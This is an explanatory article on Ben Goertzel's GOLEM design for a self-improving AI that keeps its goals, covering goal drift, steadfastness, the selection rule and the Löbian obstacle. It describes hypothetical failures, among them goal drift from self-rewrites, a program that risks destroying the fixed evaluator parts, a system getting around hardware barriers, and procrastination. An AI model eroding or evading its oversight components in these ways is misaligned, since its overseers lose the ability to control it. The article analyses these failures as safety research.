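# GOLEM: Ben Goertzel's design for a self-improving AI that keeps its goals

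## Goal drift in self-modifying AI and the origin of GOLEM

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture) is a design for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who helped start the open-source AGI project OpenCog, sketched it on his blog in 2010 and published it in a journal in 2014. He wanted a system that could rewrite most of its own software and grow far more intelligent while still pursuing the goal its builders gave it. A meta-architecture is a fixed outer structure that engineers can wrap around different AI systems to govern how they change. In GOLEM, a separate goal evaluator sits outside the parts that change.

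The problem starts with self-modification, in which a system rewrites its own program, including the parts that learn and decide. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent can in principle do this if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile enough means of acting, since its source code is then among the things it can change.

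Suppose engineers give an AI system the job of keeping a town's drinking water safe. The system judges safety by a laboratory analysis that takes two days. To decide faster, it rewrites its planner to use a chlorine sensor whose readings have always agreed with the laboratory's. A later rewrite, meant to save computing time, deletes the laboratory comparison because the planner no longer uses it. After several more rewrites, the system manages only the chlorine reading, and when a solvent that the sensor can't detect leaks into the supply, it does nothing. Each change looked like an improvement when it was made, and none was meant to change the goal. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) used the term goal drift for cases like this, in which a system starts with one top-level goal, revises its code in various ways, and ends up with different goals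 through consequences it did not intend.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any intelligent system would guard against goal drift without help. He considered goal preservation a basic drive, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues started from that argument and from the opposite worry that a clever system might swap its goals for easier ones. But Omohundro's argument concerns motive, and the water system could have had every reason to keep its goal and still have lost it, because it did not foresee the combined effect of a series of harmless-looking rewrites.

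### Keeping a goal and choosing one

Goertzel calls a system free of goal drift "steadfast". In his March 2010 blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem*, he informally defined a steadfast system as one that continues to pursue the same goals over a long period. His GOLEM paper, as quoted by a commenter under *MIRI's technical research agenda* (2014), defines it as one that "either continues to pursue the same goals it had at the start" of a long period or "stops acting altogether". Slightly more formally, if G(t) is the system's goal at time t, then the system is steadfast from time 0 to time T when, at every moment in between, either G(t) = G(0) or the system is not acting.

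The second clause makes the property much easier to satisfy, because a machine that stops acting on its first day and never starts again is steadfast. A proof of steadfastness would therefore rule out a capable system acting on goals that nobody gave it, but it wouldn't show that the system ever accomplishes anything. That is a sensible trade for many uses, though a sudden halt would be harmful if the system ran a town's water supply. The definition also doesn't specify how long "long" is.

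A steadfast AI system would keep pursuing its goal even if the goal were terrible. Goertzel separated the problem of making a system keep whatever goal it has from the problem of expressing a goal, such as benefiting people, inside the system. GOLEM addresses the first problem. He had addressed the second in an earlier post, which proposed Coherent Aggregated Volition, a way of combining the wishes of many people into one goal.

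He drew this distinction partly to compare his project with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for the idea of "Friendly AI", who hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay on its intended course. In the remarks that Goertzel quoted, Yudkowsky limited the proof to what happens inside the processor, which is close to deterministic. He did not expect to prove that an AI would have good effects on the physical world. One would try to show that the AI tries to maximize a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that "it will provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies". The words in parentheses matter because without them, a first version might pass its goal on to a second version that was free to build a third without it.

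Goertzel thought that such a proof should not be especially hard if one gave up unrestricted self-modification and kept a few basic parts of the system fixed. This does not limit how complex the remaining programs can become. However, any theorem would cover only goals that include keeping the fixed parts in place, and he accepted that someone would have to show that this class of goals is broad enough to be interesting. He planned to prove the restricted theorem first and relax its assumptions later.

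Goertzel expected a different problem to be harder. The world and our knowledge of it change, so a goal's details may need revising for the goal to stay the same in spirit. For example, a standard for safe water may need updating when a new pollutant is discovered. Goertzel called the "spirit" of a goal very subjective and offered no formal account of it.

### The Gödel machine as the rigorous alternative

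*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a self-rewriting program and proved theorems about it. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know of the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that carrying it out now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber showed that such a rewrite is the best available, because leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching longer for a better one. He also described the guarantee's limits. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent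 formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot make some real improvements because it cannot prove that they are improvements. A machine with realistic resources also cannot make those that it lacks the time or memory to prove.

When a reader of the 2010 post asked how the two ideas compared, Goertzel called the Gödel machine "an obviously infeasible architecture". He gave no reasons, but Schmidhuber's second limit suggests one: useful changes to a large, messy program seldom have short proofs that they will help over the machine's lifetime. Goertzel said his own scheme could be run in the same rigorous but impractical way, or it could use heuristic program search, which looks for programs that seem to work well without proving that they do. He admitted that with the second option, it was not clear how much one would have to assume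 about the heuristics to prove any interesting theorem, at least without "hideously complex proofs". Whether giving up proof also frees GOLEM from the known difficulties of proof-based self-trust is a separate question.

### From the 2008 note to the 2014 article

In the paper he announced in the 2008 note, Goertzel first approached the problem mathematically, without proposing an architecture. He treated self-modification as a mapping applied repeatedly, taking the initial goal g₀ to a new goal g₁, then g₁ to g₂, and so on, and considered how this sequence behaves in the long run. To represent goals that refer to themselves ("achieve this, and go on having this goal"), he used hypersets, a kind of set that can contain itself. He also suggested borrowing results from the theory of iterated random functions, which studies when such sequences settle down. He tentatively concluded that important,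 humanly desirable goals might plausibly survive. However, a sequence can settle on a stable goal that is far from g₀, which would still be goal drift. Goertzel warned readers that he had not proved anything, despite the equations, and he left open how serious the problem is in practice.

The 2010 post moved from this general analysis to a specific design. According to Goertzel, he had already drafted it when he described the problem to a Chinese friend. She joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside as it changes and keep nagging it about its original goals. He saw that this described the goal evaluator in his design, and he named the scheme the Chinese Parent meta-architecture. The "Chinese Parent Theorem" of the post's title would state that a system built this way keeps its architecture while pursuing its goal, as long as the evaluator works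 correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. Goertzel had not proved the theorem. He had completed part of a proof before turning to more practical matters, and he invited others to finish it.

Goertzel (2014) gave the idea its present name in *GOLEM*, an article in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* that later appeared as a chapter in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Vincent Müller. His claim is weaker there than in the 2010 post, whose full title described AGI as "provably steadfast". In the article's abstract, he offers "an informal but careful argument" that GOLEM "may be capable" of keeping its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He aims for systems that are massively intelligent and self-improving, probably beneficial, and almost surely not destructive. The greater confidence about avoiding destruction fits the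 longer definition of steadfastness, since a system that stops acting when it can't safely continue will destroy little, even though it does no good.

Nobody appears to have reported building GOLEM, so the case for the design rests on reasoning that has not been checked against a running system. In 2010 Goertzel called the approach "not extraordinarily impractical" because he thought OpenCog or another practical AGI system could serve as its starting point, but he did not describe building it. The abstract of the 2014 article mentions an architecture and an argument, but no experiment. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel complained that the long debate over value preservation had concerned "agents no one has built", a description that fits GOLEM, though he did not mention it there.

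### Whether goals can or should stay fixed

Several people doubted the aim itself, the earliest being a commenter on the 2008 note. Goertzel had considered biasing a system toward keeping its objectives, for cases in which abandoning them would look deceptively good. The commenter replied that if the designers can foresee such traps, so can the system, which can then be wary of them without a new top-level goal. The commenter added that any second goal the system must trade off against the first will make it expect to achieve less of the first, if only because guarding the goal system uses resources. Keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it, the commenter wrote, but logic does not guarantee this, and the commenter asked why a system should keep a goal when doing so is not the best way to achieve it.

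This is a good objection to preserving goals as an end in itself, but a weaker one to preserving them as a precaution. The commenter exempted an AI that is and will remain less intelligent than people, assuming that any other system could patch its goals later if it had to. But a self-improving system makes its earliest rewrites when it is least able to foresee their effects, and once its goal has drifted, it no longer has a reason to restore the original.

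Bob Mottram, commenting on the 2010 post, wrote that any system unable to adjust its goals is sure to die out sooner or later. He argued that a goal that holds up everywhere has to be extremely vague, something like "keep surviving", and that anything more elaborate will eventually break down in a changing environment full of other adapting entities. Goertzel largely agreed, but he quoted Keynes's line about all of us being dead in the long run and said he was designing for the medium term. He added that the evaluator would change anyway, because the people who defined its goals would change along with the AGI, "for a while". He pictured humanity growing into something godlike over perhaps a thousand years, with steadfast AGIs keeping the process gradual.

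The reply concedes a good deal. It turns "a long period of time" into a transition with an end, and if people keep revising the evaluator, the system keeps deferring to the evaluator but does not keep any particular goal. But Mottram's argument is less general than it sounds. A system can change its methods completely while keeping one final goal, and the pressure he described is strongest on systems that must compete with others on equal terms.

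Mark Friedenbach made the most direct attack, using GOLEM's own definition, in a discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the forum LessWrong. The agenda sets out plans for making advanced AI reliable by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Friedenbach argued that human-like intelligence is a network of learned heuristics, and that no snapshot of that network is generally intelligent. In his view, the generality comes from the way the network drifts over time, without inherent constraints, until it can become any other specialized problem solver. A steadfast human-like general intelligence would therefore be a contradiction in terms. Another participant added that if such a mind can become any problem solver, it can become an unfriendly one.

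Nate Soares, who had written the agenda with Benja Fallenstein, answered Friedenbach under the name So8res. He agreed that any reasoner with limited computing power must keep learning new heuristics and moving through the space of problem solvers. He denied that this rules out reliability, and asked Friedenbach to think of a sense of "reliable" in which such a system could be reliable, though not by default. Friedenbach could not, and said he meant Goertzel's definition. Soares doubted that he could get his point across in the time he had, and left the exchange without saying what he thought of that definition.

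Soares still had the stronger argument, because Friedenbach did not establish a premise his conclusion depends on, that a mind's goals are made of the same drifting heuristics as its skills. That may well be true of people, but it is not true of GOLEM, whose goal Goertzel put in a separate component so that everything else could drift. Even a human-like mind could satisfy the definition that Friedenbach cited without contradiction, by halting before it acted on a changed goal. When a third commenter pressed him, Friedenbach narrowed his claim to minds that work like human psychology, and said that truly fixed goals would set a system apart from humans. Goertzel later partly agreed, writing in 2020 that there was no known reason to believe that AGIs with closely human-like goals would escape radical drift. Friedenbach's remaining point was that in designs people can build, the structure of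 an intelligence and the drift of its goals affect each other. This applies directly to GOLEM, because its fixed evaluator has to keep scoring futures for a system whose every other idea may have changed.

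## How GOLEM chooses its next program and why its goals should survive

GOLEM has seven parts. It can replace three of them as it learns. The other four stay in place and either evaluate the replacements or store the evidence used to do so. The table follows the list in Goertzel's 2010 post.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out | Fixed or replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | A possible future, including the state of the system's own programs | A score for how well that future fulfills the goal | Fixed, and outside the system |
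| Historical Repository | The system's past states and actions, and facts about its surroundings | Data for testing predictions | Fixed structure, changing contents |
| Operating Program | Information about the current situation | The system's actions | Replaceable |
| Predictor | A candidate Operating Program and a possible future | The odds that the program leads to that future | Replaceable |
| Searcher | A measure of what makes a program good | A new program that does well on that measure | Replaceable |
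| Tester | A candidate Predictor and the stored history | An estimate of the Predictor's quality | Fixed |
| Metaprogram | Candidate programs and their scores | The choice of new Searcher, Predictor and Operating Program, and each search's share of computing resources | Fixed |

Only the Goal Evaluator has to contain the goal. The replaceable parts predict, search and act, and the builders could take their first versions from an existing AI system such as OpenCog. In the abstract of the 2014 article, Goertzel mentions a role for "a powerful narrow-AI subcomponent as a probability estimator", which matches the Predictor's job. A narrow AI system is built for a single kind of task, so the Predictor would not need general intelligence.

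Goertzel added an eighth part to the list in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a survey of his theoretical work. This part, a replaceable Memory Manager, decides what to store in the Historical Repository and what to delete to make room. This gives a replaceable part some control over the evidence that the fixed Tester uses. Goertzel also called the Goal Evaluator a "component", whereas the 2010 post had described it as an external system.

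### One round of selection

Goertzel did not specify the order of the searches, but it makes sense to start with the Predictor because the other two depend on it. Suppose a GOLEM runs the town water supply from the earlier example, and its Historical Repository holds three years of valve settings, chemical doses and laboratory results, along with the programs running at the time.

The Searcher looks for candidate Predictors, and the Tester scores each one by backtesting, which means checking how well it would have predicted past events. For instance, the Tester could give a candidate the records up to the end of December, then compare the odds it gives for various January outcomes with January's records. A candidate that gave 70% odds to what happened would score higher than one that gave 20%. The Metaprogram then installs the best Predictor found. The Tester is hard-wired, so the system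 cannot make a poor Predictor score well by lowering the standard.

The Metaprogram also uses the current Searcher to look for a better Searcher. It evaluates each candidate by the programs the candidate finds, using the Predictor to estimate how good those programs are. Improvement could compound because a better Searcher helps find better versions of all three replaceable parts, including itself.

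The Searcher proposes candidates for the next Operating Program, the Predictor estimates the probability of each possible future under each candidate, and the Goal Evaluator scores those futures. The Metaprogram combines the probabilities and scores and installs the best candidate. It relies on an estimate, whereas a Gödel machine requires a proof. A much better program may exist that the Searcher has not found. As the new program runs, the Historical Repository records the results for use in the next round. A fixed algorithm adjusts how much computing time each of the three searches gets.

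*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an overview of a newer version of OpenCog, describes what Goertzel thinks a better Operating Program might look like. He expects an intelligent system to do well when its internal structure resembles its environment in the ways that matter for its goals. If the environment has several levels and the goals divide along the same lines, the program should probably have levels too. For example, a program running a water system might come to use one layer for the whole network, one for districts and one for single pumps. GOLEM would detect such a pattern and rebuild its Operating Program to fit.

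The 2023 overview also adds to the cycle systematic tests before the system updates its code and the option of rolling back to the old code if the new code works badly. The Historical Repository already stores past internal states, so it could hold what a rollback needs. For minds with far more computing power than today's, the overview also suggests keeping earlier versions, using them to assess the current one, and occasionally rolling back. This would directly check for goal drift, but rolling back helps only while something that can detect the problem still works.

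### The selection rule

Goertzel described the rule for choosing an Operating Program in words, as picking the one with "the maximum expected goal achievement". In symbols, which are a reconstruction, the Metaprogram picks the program P that gives the largest value of

Σ_W Pr(W | P, H) × G(W)

Here W is a possible future, H is the stored history, Pr(W | P, H) is the Predictor's estimate of the chance that W follows if P runs, and G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score for W. The sum runs over all possible futures. No real computer could list them all, so a working GOLEM would have to group similar futures or sample some of them.

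An invented case with three possible futures shows how the rule works. In the first, the town has safe water all year and GOLEM's fixed parts are intact, which scores 1. In the second, the fixed parts are intact but the water is safe only most of the time, which scores 0.6. In the third, GOLEM has lost its fixed parts, which scores 0. Program A is cautious, and its chances of leading to the three futures are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Program B controls the water better but takes over memory that the Metaprogram needs, and its chances are 0.8, 0 and 0.2. Program A's expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.74, and B's is 0.80. The Metaprogram therefore installs B, although B is twice as likely to destroy the fixed parts that protect the goal.

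In this example the goal already includes keeping the fixed parts, since a future without them scores 0. B still wins, because its better chance of complete success outweighs its extra risk of losing them. The two programs tie if that loss scores −0.6, and A wins if it scores anything lower. At −1, A wins by 0.64 to 0.60. Whether the fixed parts survive therefore depends on how heavily the goal weights them, and in his post, Goertzel says only that the goal includes preserving them as a subgoal.

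A very heavy penalty can also stop useful programs from running. A third program that does nothing would leave the fixed parts intact but achieve nothing, so it would score 0. Once losing the fixed parts scores below −7.4, A's expected score is negative too, and GOLEM would choose the idle program. None of GOLEM's seven parts is meant to halt the system, but a harsh enough penalty would produce the kind of halt that the 2014 definition of steadfastness allows. The builders would have to set the penalty high enough to rule out reckless programs but low enough to let useful ones run, before knowing what programs the Searcher would find.

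The wording of the rule also matters. Elsewhere in the same post, Goertzel described the best program as the one with the "highest probability of goal achievement". If only the first future counts as achieving the goal, B wins by 0.8 to 0.5, no matter how bad losing the fixed parts would be. The argument for steadfastness works better with expected scores, because they can reflect how bad a failure is.

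### The argument for steadfastness

GOLEM protects its fixed parts in two ways. First, the Metaprogram in the 2010 design replaces only the Searcher, the Predictor and the Operating Program, so the normal selection process leaves the fixed parts unchanged. However, the Operating Program acts on the world, including the computer that GOLEM runs on, so its actions could still damage or remove a fixed part. The second protection, the preservation subgoal, is meant to prevent this by giving low scores to futures in which it happens.

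Suppose all the fixed parts are in place when a round begins. The Metaprogram installs the program with the highest expected score. If losing the fixed parts lowers the score enough, and the predictions are accurate, that program will very probably leave them intact. The next round then starts with the same Goal Evaluator and selection rule, so the same reasoning applies, however much the replaceable parts have changed.

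Goertzel stated three premises for this argument in 2010. One is that the goal includes a subgoal of preserving the meta-architecture. Without this subgoal, the Goal Evaluator could give the highest score to a future in which the town has safe water but the system has discarded the Goal Evaluator, and nothing would then ensure that later versions pursued the goal. The subgoal serves the same purpose as the words "including this clause" in Yudkowsky's description of a provably Friendly AI.

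Another is that the Goal Evaluator "does its job correctly". This is difficult because it has to score futures that its builders never imagined, and detect whether the fixed parts still work in a system whose other programs may have become very hard to understand. Goertzel wrote that it is hard to estimate how well the Goal Evaluator will do its job in the real world. He thought that if his theorem held, the problem of making an AGI predictably beneficial would largely reduce to building a good Goal Evaluator.

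He also assumed that "no one messes with the underlying hardware". It's not clear whether "no one" includes the system itself. If it does, he assumed part of what the theorem was supposed to prove. If it means only outsiders, he still has to show that the Operating Program will leave the hardware alone. That reading makes the theorem more useful, because engineers can lock a server room against outsiders, but a highly intelligent system might find ways around any barrier they design.

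The argument also depends on several assumptions that Goertzel did not list as premises. The most important is that the predictions are accurate enough, particularly about whether a candidate will damage the fixed parts. The Tester can check a Predictor's estimates only against what happened under programs that have already run, but the Predictor mainly has to estimate what an untried program will do. So a Predictor could pass every test on three years of water records and still misjudge a new kind of program.

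As the worked example shows, another missing premise is that the goal gives enough weight to preservation. The Searcher must also find at least one acceptable candidate. If every program it proposes is dangerous, the rule as Goertzel described it still selects the least bad one. Builders could easily fix this by always including the current program and an idle program among the candidates. Schmidhuber's design has a similar safeguard, since it compares every rewrite with leaving the code as it is.

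Even if all these premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, and small risks add up over many replacements. The fixed parts have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 replacements if each new program has a 0.1% chance of destroying them. A 99% chance of survival would require a risk of about 0.001% per replacement. The total risk is lower if the risk per replacement shrinks as the Predictor improves. If it starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2%, however many replacements follow. But GOLEM's programs are supposed to become more powerful and less familiar as it improves, which could increase the risk.

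How far ahead the Predictor looks also matters. If the futures it considers end at the next replacement, each small risk looks acceptable on its own, and the Metaprogram never adds them up. Predictions that extend over centuries would include the total risk, but they are much harder to make. Goertzel didn't specify how far ahead the Predictor should look.

Goertzel has only sketched the argument. In 2010 he called the proposed theorem a "vague conjecture", though he thought it could "very likely" be proved, and in 2021 he said the 2014 article contained "a sketch of a formal argument". Müller (2016), summarizing the article in his editorial for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that GOLEM may be able to preserve its "initial – benevolent – goals". Whether the goals are benevolent depends on what the builders choose, not on the design.

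The argument also doesn't show that GOLEM would achieve the radical improvement in intelligence that Goertzel hopes for in the 2014 abstract. None of the argument's premises implies that the Searcher will find much better programs, or find them quickly. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel acknowledged that it may be hard to show formally that a GOLEM built on a system like OpenCog would improve at a useful rate.

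### The regress of evaluators

Since so much depends on the Goal Evaluator, it would help if it could become more capable along with the rest of the system. It could be built as a GOLEM too, so that it can improve its judgment without changing its purpose, but this second GOLEM would need its own Goal Evaluator to specify its goals. Goertzel called this evaluator the "Chinese Grandparent", extending the joke that gave the 2010 design its name. Building the grandparent as a GOLEM would require a great-grandparent, and so on.

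Goertzel concluded that the series has to end with an evaluator that works in some other way. He suggested a human, hard-wired code, or Coherent Aggregated Volition, his scheme for combining many people's wishes. Each has a weakness. A human could not score the huge number of futures GOLEM compares in each round, and could at best set general standards for a faster evaluator at the level below. Hard-wired code is fast and does not change, but it brings back the inflexibility that the extra levels were meant to remove. The combined wishes of a population would change over time, as Goertzel accepted in his reply to Mottram.

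Adding levels therefore still requires assuming that the top evaluator is correct. Each level also brings its own Predictor and Searcher, which can fail. If three levels each have a 99% chance of working, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three work is about 97%. The extra levels could still be worthwhile if the top evaluator has an easier job than the ones below. Checking once a year whether an evaluator still makes sensible judgments about water safety may be easier than scoring millions of possible futures. Goertzel did not argue this, and it would hold only if bad judgments were easy to spot in a sample.

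### Fixed and adaptive versions

In the 2021 survey, Goertzel described the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the Historical Repository as "potentially fixed". In a "fixed GOLEM" they never change, while in an "adaptive GOLEM" any part of the system can change with experience. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe and the adaptive one better at learning. He also thought the adaptive version had some ethical and aesthetic advantages, because it avoids permanently binding an advanced system to rules written by much less intelligent ones.

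The round-by-round argument does not apply to the adaptive version, because it requires every round to start with the same Goal Evaluator and selection rule. An adaptive GOLEM would need some standard for accepting a new Goal Evaluator. If the old evaluator supplies that standard, each evaluator has to judge its successor well, and small errors can accumulate over many replacements. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes an intermediate design in which experience can change the top-level goals, but usually much more slowly than the rest of the system changes. That might give people time to notice a bad change, but it doesn't limit how far the goals can eventually move. The overview says the way goals would evolve in such a system is "not at all well understood".

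## Whether the Löbian obstacle applies to GOLEM

The strictest standard an adaptive GOLEM could apply to a new Goal Evaluator would be a proof that the replacement is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits such proofs when the new part will itself act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies this theorem to self-modifying AI. A property "tiles" if each version of a system passes it on to the next. The Löbian obstacle is that a system acting only on proofs cannot in general prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy. GOLEM in its fixed form avoids this obstacle mainly because it relies on estimates, and to a lesser extent because some of its parts never change.

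### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent or inconsistent formal theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ S for "T proves the statement S", and □S for the statement that a proof of S in T exists. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□S → S), then T ⊢ S.

The part in brackets means "if T proves S, then S is true". Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this for every S, but T can prove it only when T also proves S. When S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the bracketed part means that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out.

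Löb's theorem follows in a few lines from its special case, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □S → S, and add "not S" to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of S. But T has no proof of S exactly when adding "not S" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent. "Not S" therefore contradicts T, so T proves S.

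### Why a proof-based system can't approve its successor

Suppose a water controller, A, takes an action only if the theory T proves that the action is safe. A is considering handing control to a successor, B, which has a better planner but follows the same rule, also using T. Before the handover, A must prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.

1. From B's code, A proves that if B takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe".
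2. A wants to conclude that b is safe.
3. To get there, A needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe.

B could empty the whole chlorine store into the reservoir. A has no proof that this is safe, and should not have one, so it can't even prove that the action would be safe if B found a proof that it was. A therefore can't approve B, although B follows the same rule as A.

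Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyzed a version in which the agent must prove that an action does at least as well as a default. In that version, the missing step would let T prove that every available action does at least as well as the default, which would make the default the worst possible choice.

A needs the general step because a successor worth building will meet situations that A has not analyzed. If A could work out exactly what B would do, it could check each action instead. The obstacle also affects a system that stays unchanged, since B could be an exact copy of A. Fallenstein and Soares showed that this causes trouble for Gödel machines, which cannot prove that their own theory is consistent. Such a machine can't prove that its unchanged self won't later use a contradiction to justify an arbitrary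 rewrite, which could happen to be the best one. So it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged.

### Partial ways around the obstacle

The standard way around the Löbian obstacle gives each successor a weaker theory. T₀ is a trusted theory, such as ordinary set theory. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement S, the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because none of these theories contains such axioms about itself. A controller using T₃ can approve a successor using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀. The last controller can't approve another that uses T₀, so the sequence ends after three rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares started from T₇ and got seven rewrites. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand, but each version would still reason from weaker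 axioms than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to make the system more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in these sequences can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one reliable for a limited class of statements. These are claims that a computer could check case by case, such as "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". Many safety properties can be stated this way, but not every goal can.

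A scheme that allows too much trust fails in the opposite way. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated this with an agent whose goal is for someone or something to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that waiting is acceptable, and because the same reasoning applies at every later step, it never presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox. It also affects a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues built to get around the Löbian obstacle, so using probabilities does not guarantee sensible self-trust.

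GOLEM could procrastinate in a similar way. If its goal includes replacing a corroded water main but sets no deadline, a program that leaves the job to a later program could score as well as one that does it now. Backtesting would expose a Predictor that kept forecasting a replacement by next year, but not one that forecast a replacement "eventually", because no finite record can refute that forecast. The builders could avoid the problem by setting deadlines or scoring earlier success higher.

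### When GOLEM faces the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares cited GOLEM for its stated aims, but they applied the obstacle to Gödel machines. Their own model resembles GOLEM in separating the part that proposes from the part that decides. A "suggester", which the builders need not fully trust, proposes an action with a proof, and a simple verifier checks the proof. If the check fails, the agent takes a default action, which could be to do nothing. In GOLEM, a Searcher proposes programs and fixed parts decide, but the Metaprogram requires a high expected score rather than a proof.

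Because of that difference, Löb's theorem doesn't apply to GOLEM. The theorem depends on rules that provability obeys, one of which is that if T proves A, and proves that A implies B, then T proves B. High probability doesn't obey this rule. If A and "A implies B" each have a probability of 99%, B is only guaranteed a probability of at least 98%, and with fifty such premises the guarantee for the conclusion falls to 50%. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

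However, GOLEM has to avoid treating high probabilities as certainties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which treat belief as all or nothing, become inconsistent when an agent can use them to reason about itself. If GOLEM rounded 99% up to certainty and then reasoned from it deductively, it could run into the obstacle again.

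GOLEM's fixed parts protect it from the Löbian obstacle less than one might expect. The Metaprogram never changes, so it never has to approve another Metaprogram. But when Goertzel compared GOLEM with the Gödel machine, he mentioned a rigorous, impractical way to run it. Suppose the builders ran it that way, and the Metaprogram installed a program only if T proved that the long-run results would be good. Those results would depend on later rounds, in which the same Metaprogram would accept programs because of proofs in T. To prove that the later rounds would go well, the Metaprogram would need the step that Löb's theorem rules out.

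The fixed parts do make a more modest kind of proof useful. The Metaprogram could require a proof only that a candidate will leave the fixed parts intact until the next selection. Such a proof covers one program over one period, and it involves no trust in later proofs unless the candidate itself acts on proofs in T. An outside mathematician could then combine the results from each round, as in the earlier argument for steadfastness. She doesn't face the Löbian obstacle, because she can believe that T's theorems are true, or prove it in a stronger theory, so T doesn't have to establish its own reliability. Goertzel's proposed Chinese Parent Theorem would be an outside proof of this sort, so Löb's theorem is no reason to think it impossible.

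Others have considered restrictions like GOLEM's. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators*, which invited people to work on tiling, preferred to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the AI built on it became very powerful. The commenter thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI would have desirable properties.

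The obstacle returns in full if GOLEM has to prove that it will stay steadfast through all its later proof-based decisions. Yudkowsky's provably Friendly AI would face the same problem if it had to produce the proof itself, using the same theory at every step. The obstacle also returns if an adaptive GOLEM replaces its Metaprogram only when T proves the replacement safe, and the replacement follows the same rule. The old and new Metaprograms are then in the same position as controllers A and B.

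Builders might still want proofs, because estimates are a poor way to show that a risk is very low. In the earlier calculation, a program's risk of destroying the fixed parts had to be below 0.001%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and a newly found program has no such record. Fallenstein and Soares expected self-improving systems to use some form of logic whenever they needed very high confidence in a property of a future version's code.

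Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, was more skeptical of proof, arguing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proofs about the environment rest on assumed probabilities and so are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a strong objection to a proof that the town will have safe water, but a weaker one to a proof that a program never writes to the memory holding the Metaprogram. That proof depends on the hardware working as specified, but not on a model of the town.

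### Judging a program smarter than the Predictor

Even if GOLEM never uses a proof, its Predictor has to assess programs that may be more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein and Soares gave the name "Vingean reflection" to an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The main constraint, according to their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that an agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor abstractly.

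They added that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect this constraint. GOLEM's selection rule has the same form, and it works only if the Predictor can supply the probabilities. The Predictor could run a candidate program on sample inputs, but it couldn't test every situation the program might face, and simulating a candidate that needed the whole computer would take as long as using it.

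People sometimes make justified predictions about systems that outperform them. The explainer *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games. From this they could conclude that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so.

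GOLEM's Predictor would need to reach similar conclusions, for example that a candidate will keep the water safe by some means and leave the Metaprogram alone. Its task would often be harder than that of Deep Blue's programmers, who designed the search themselves and knew it could output only chess moves. GOLEM's Searcher may find a program whose workings nobody understands, and that program can act on the computer it runs on. Builders could make the task easier by limiting candidates to forms the Predictor can analyze, though this might exclude some of the most capable programs.

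### What probabilistic self-trust can offer

The Predictor has to deal with uncertainty about the world and also about what a program will do when there isn't time to run it. Ordinary probability theory handles the second kind badly because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, a perfect Bayesian reasoner that knew the definition of π would have to know its 87,653rd digit.

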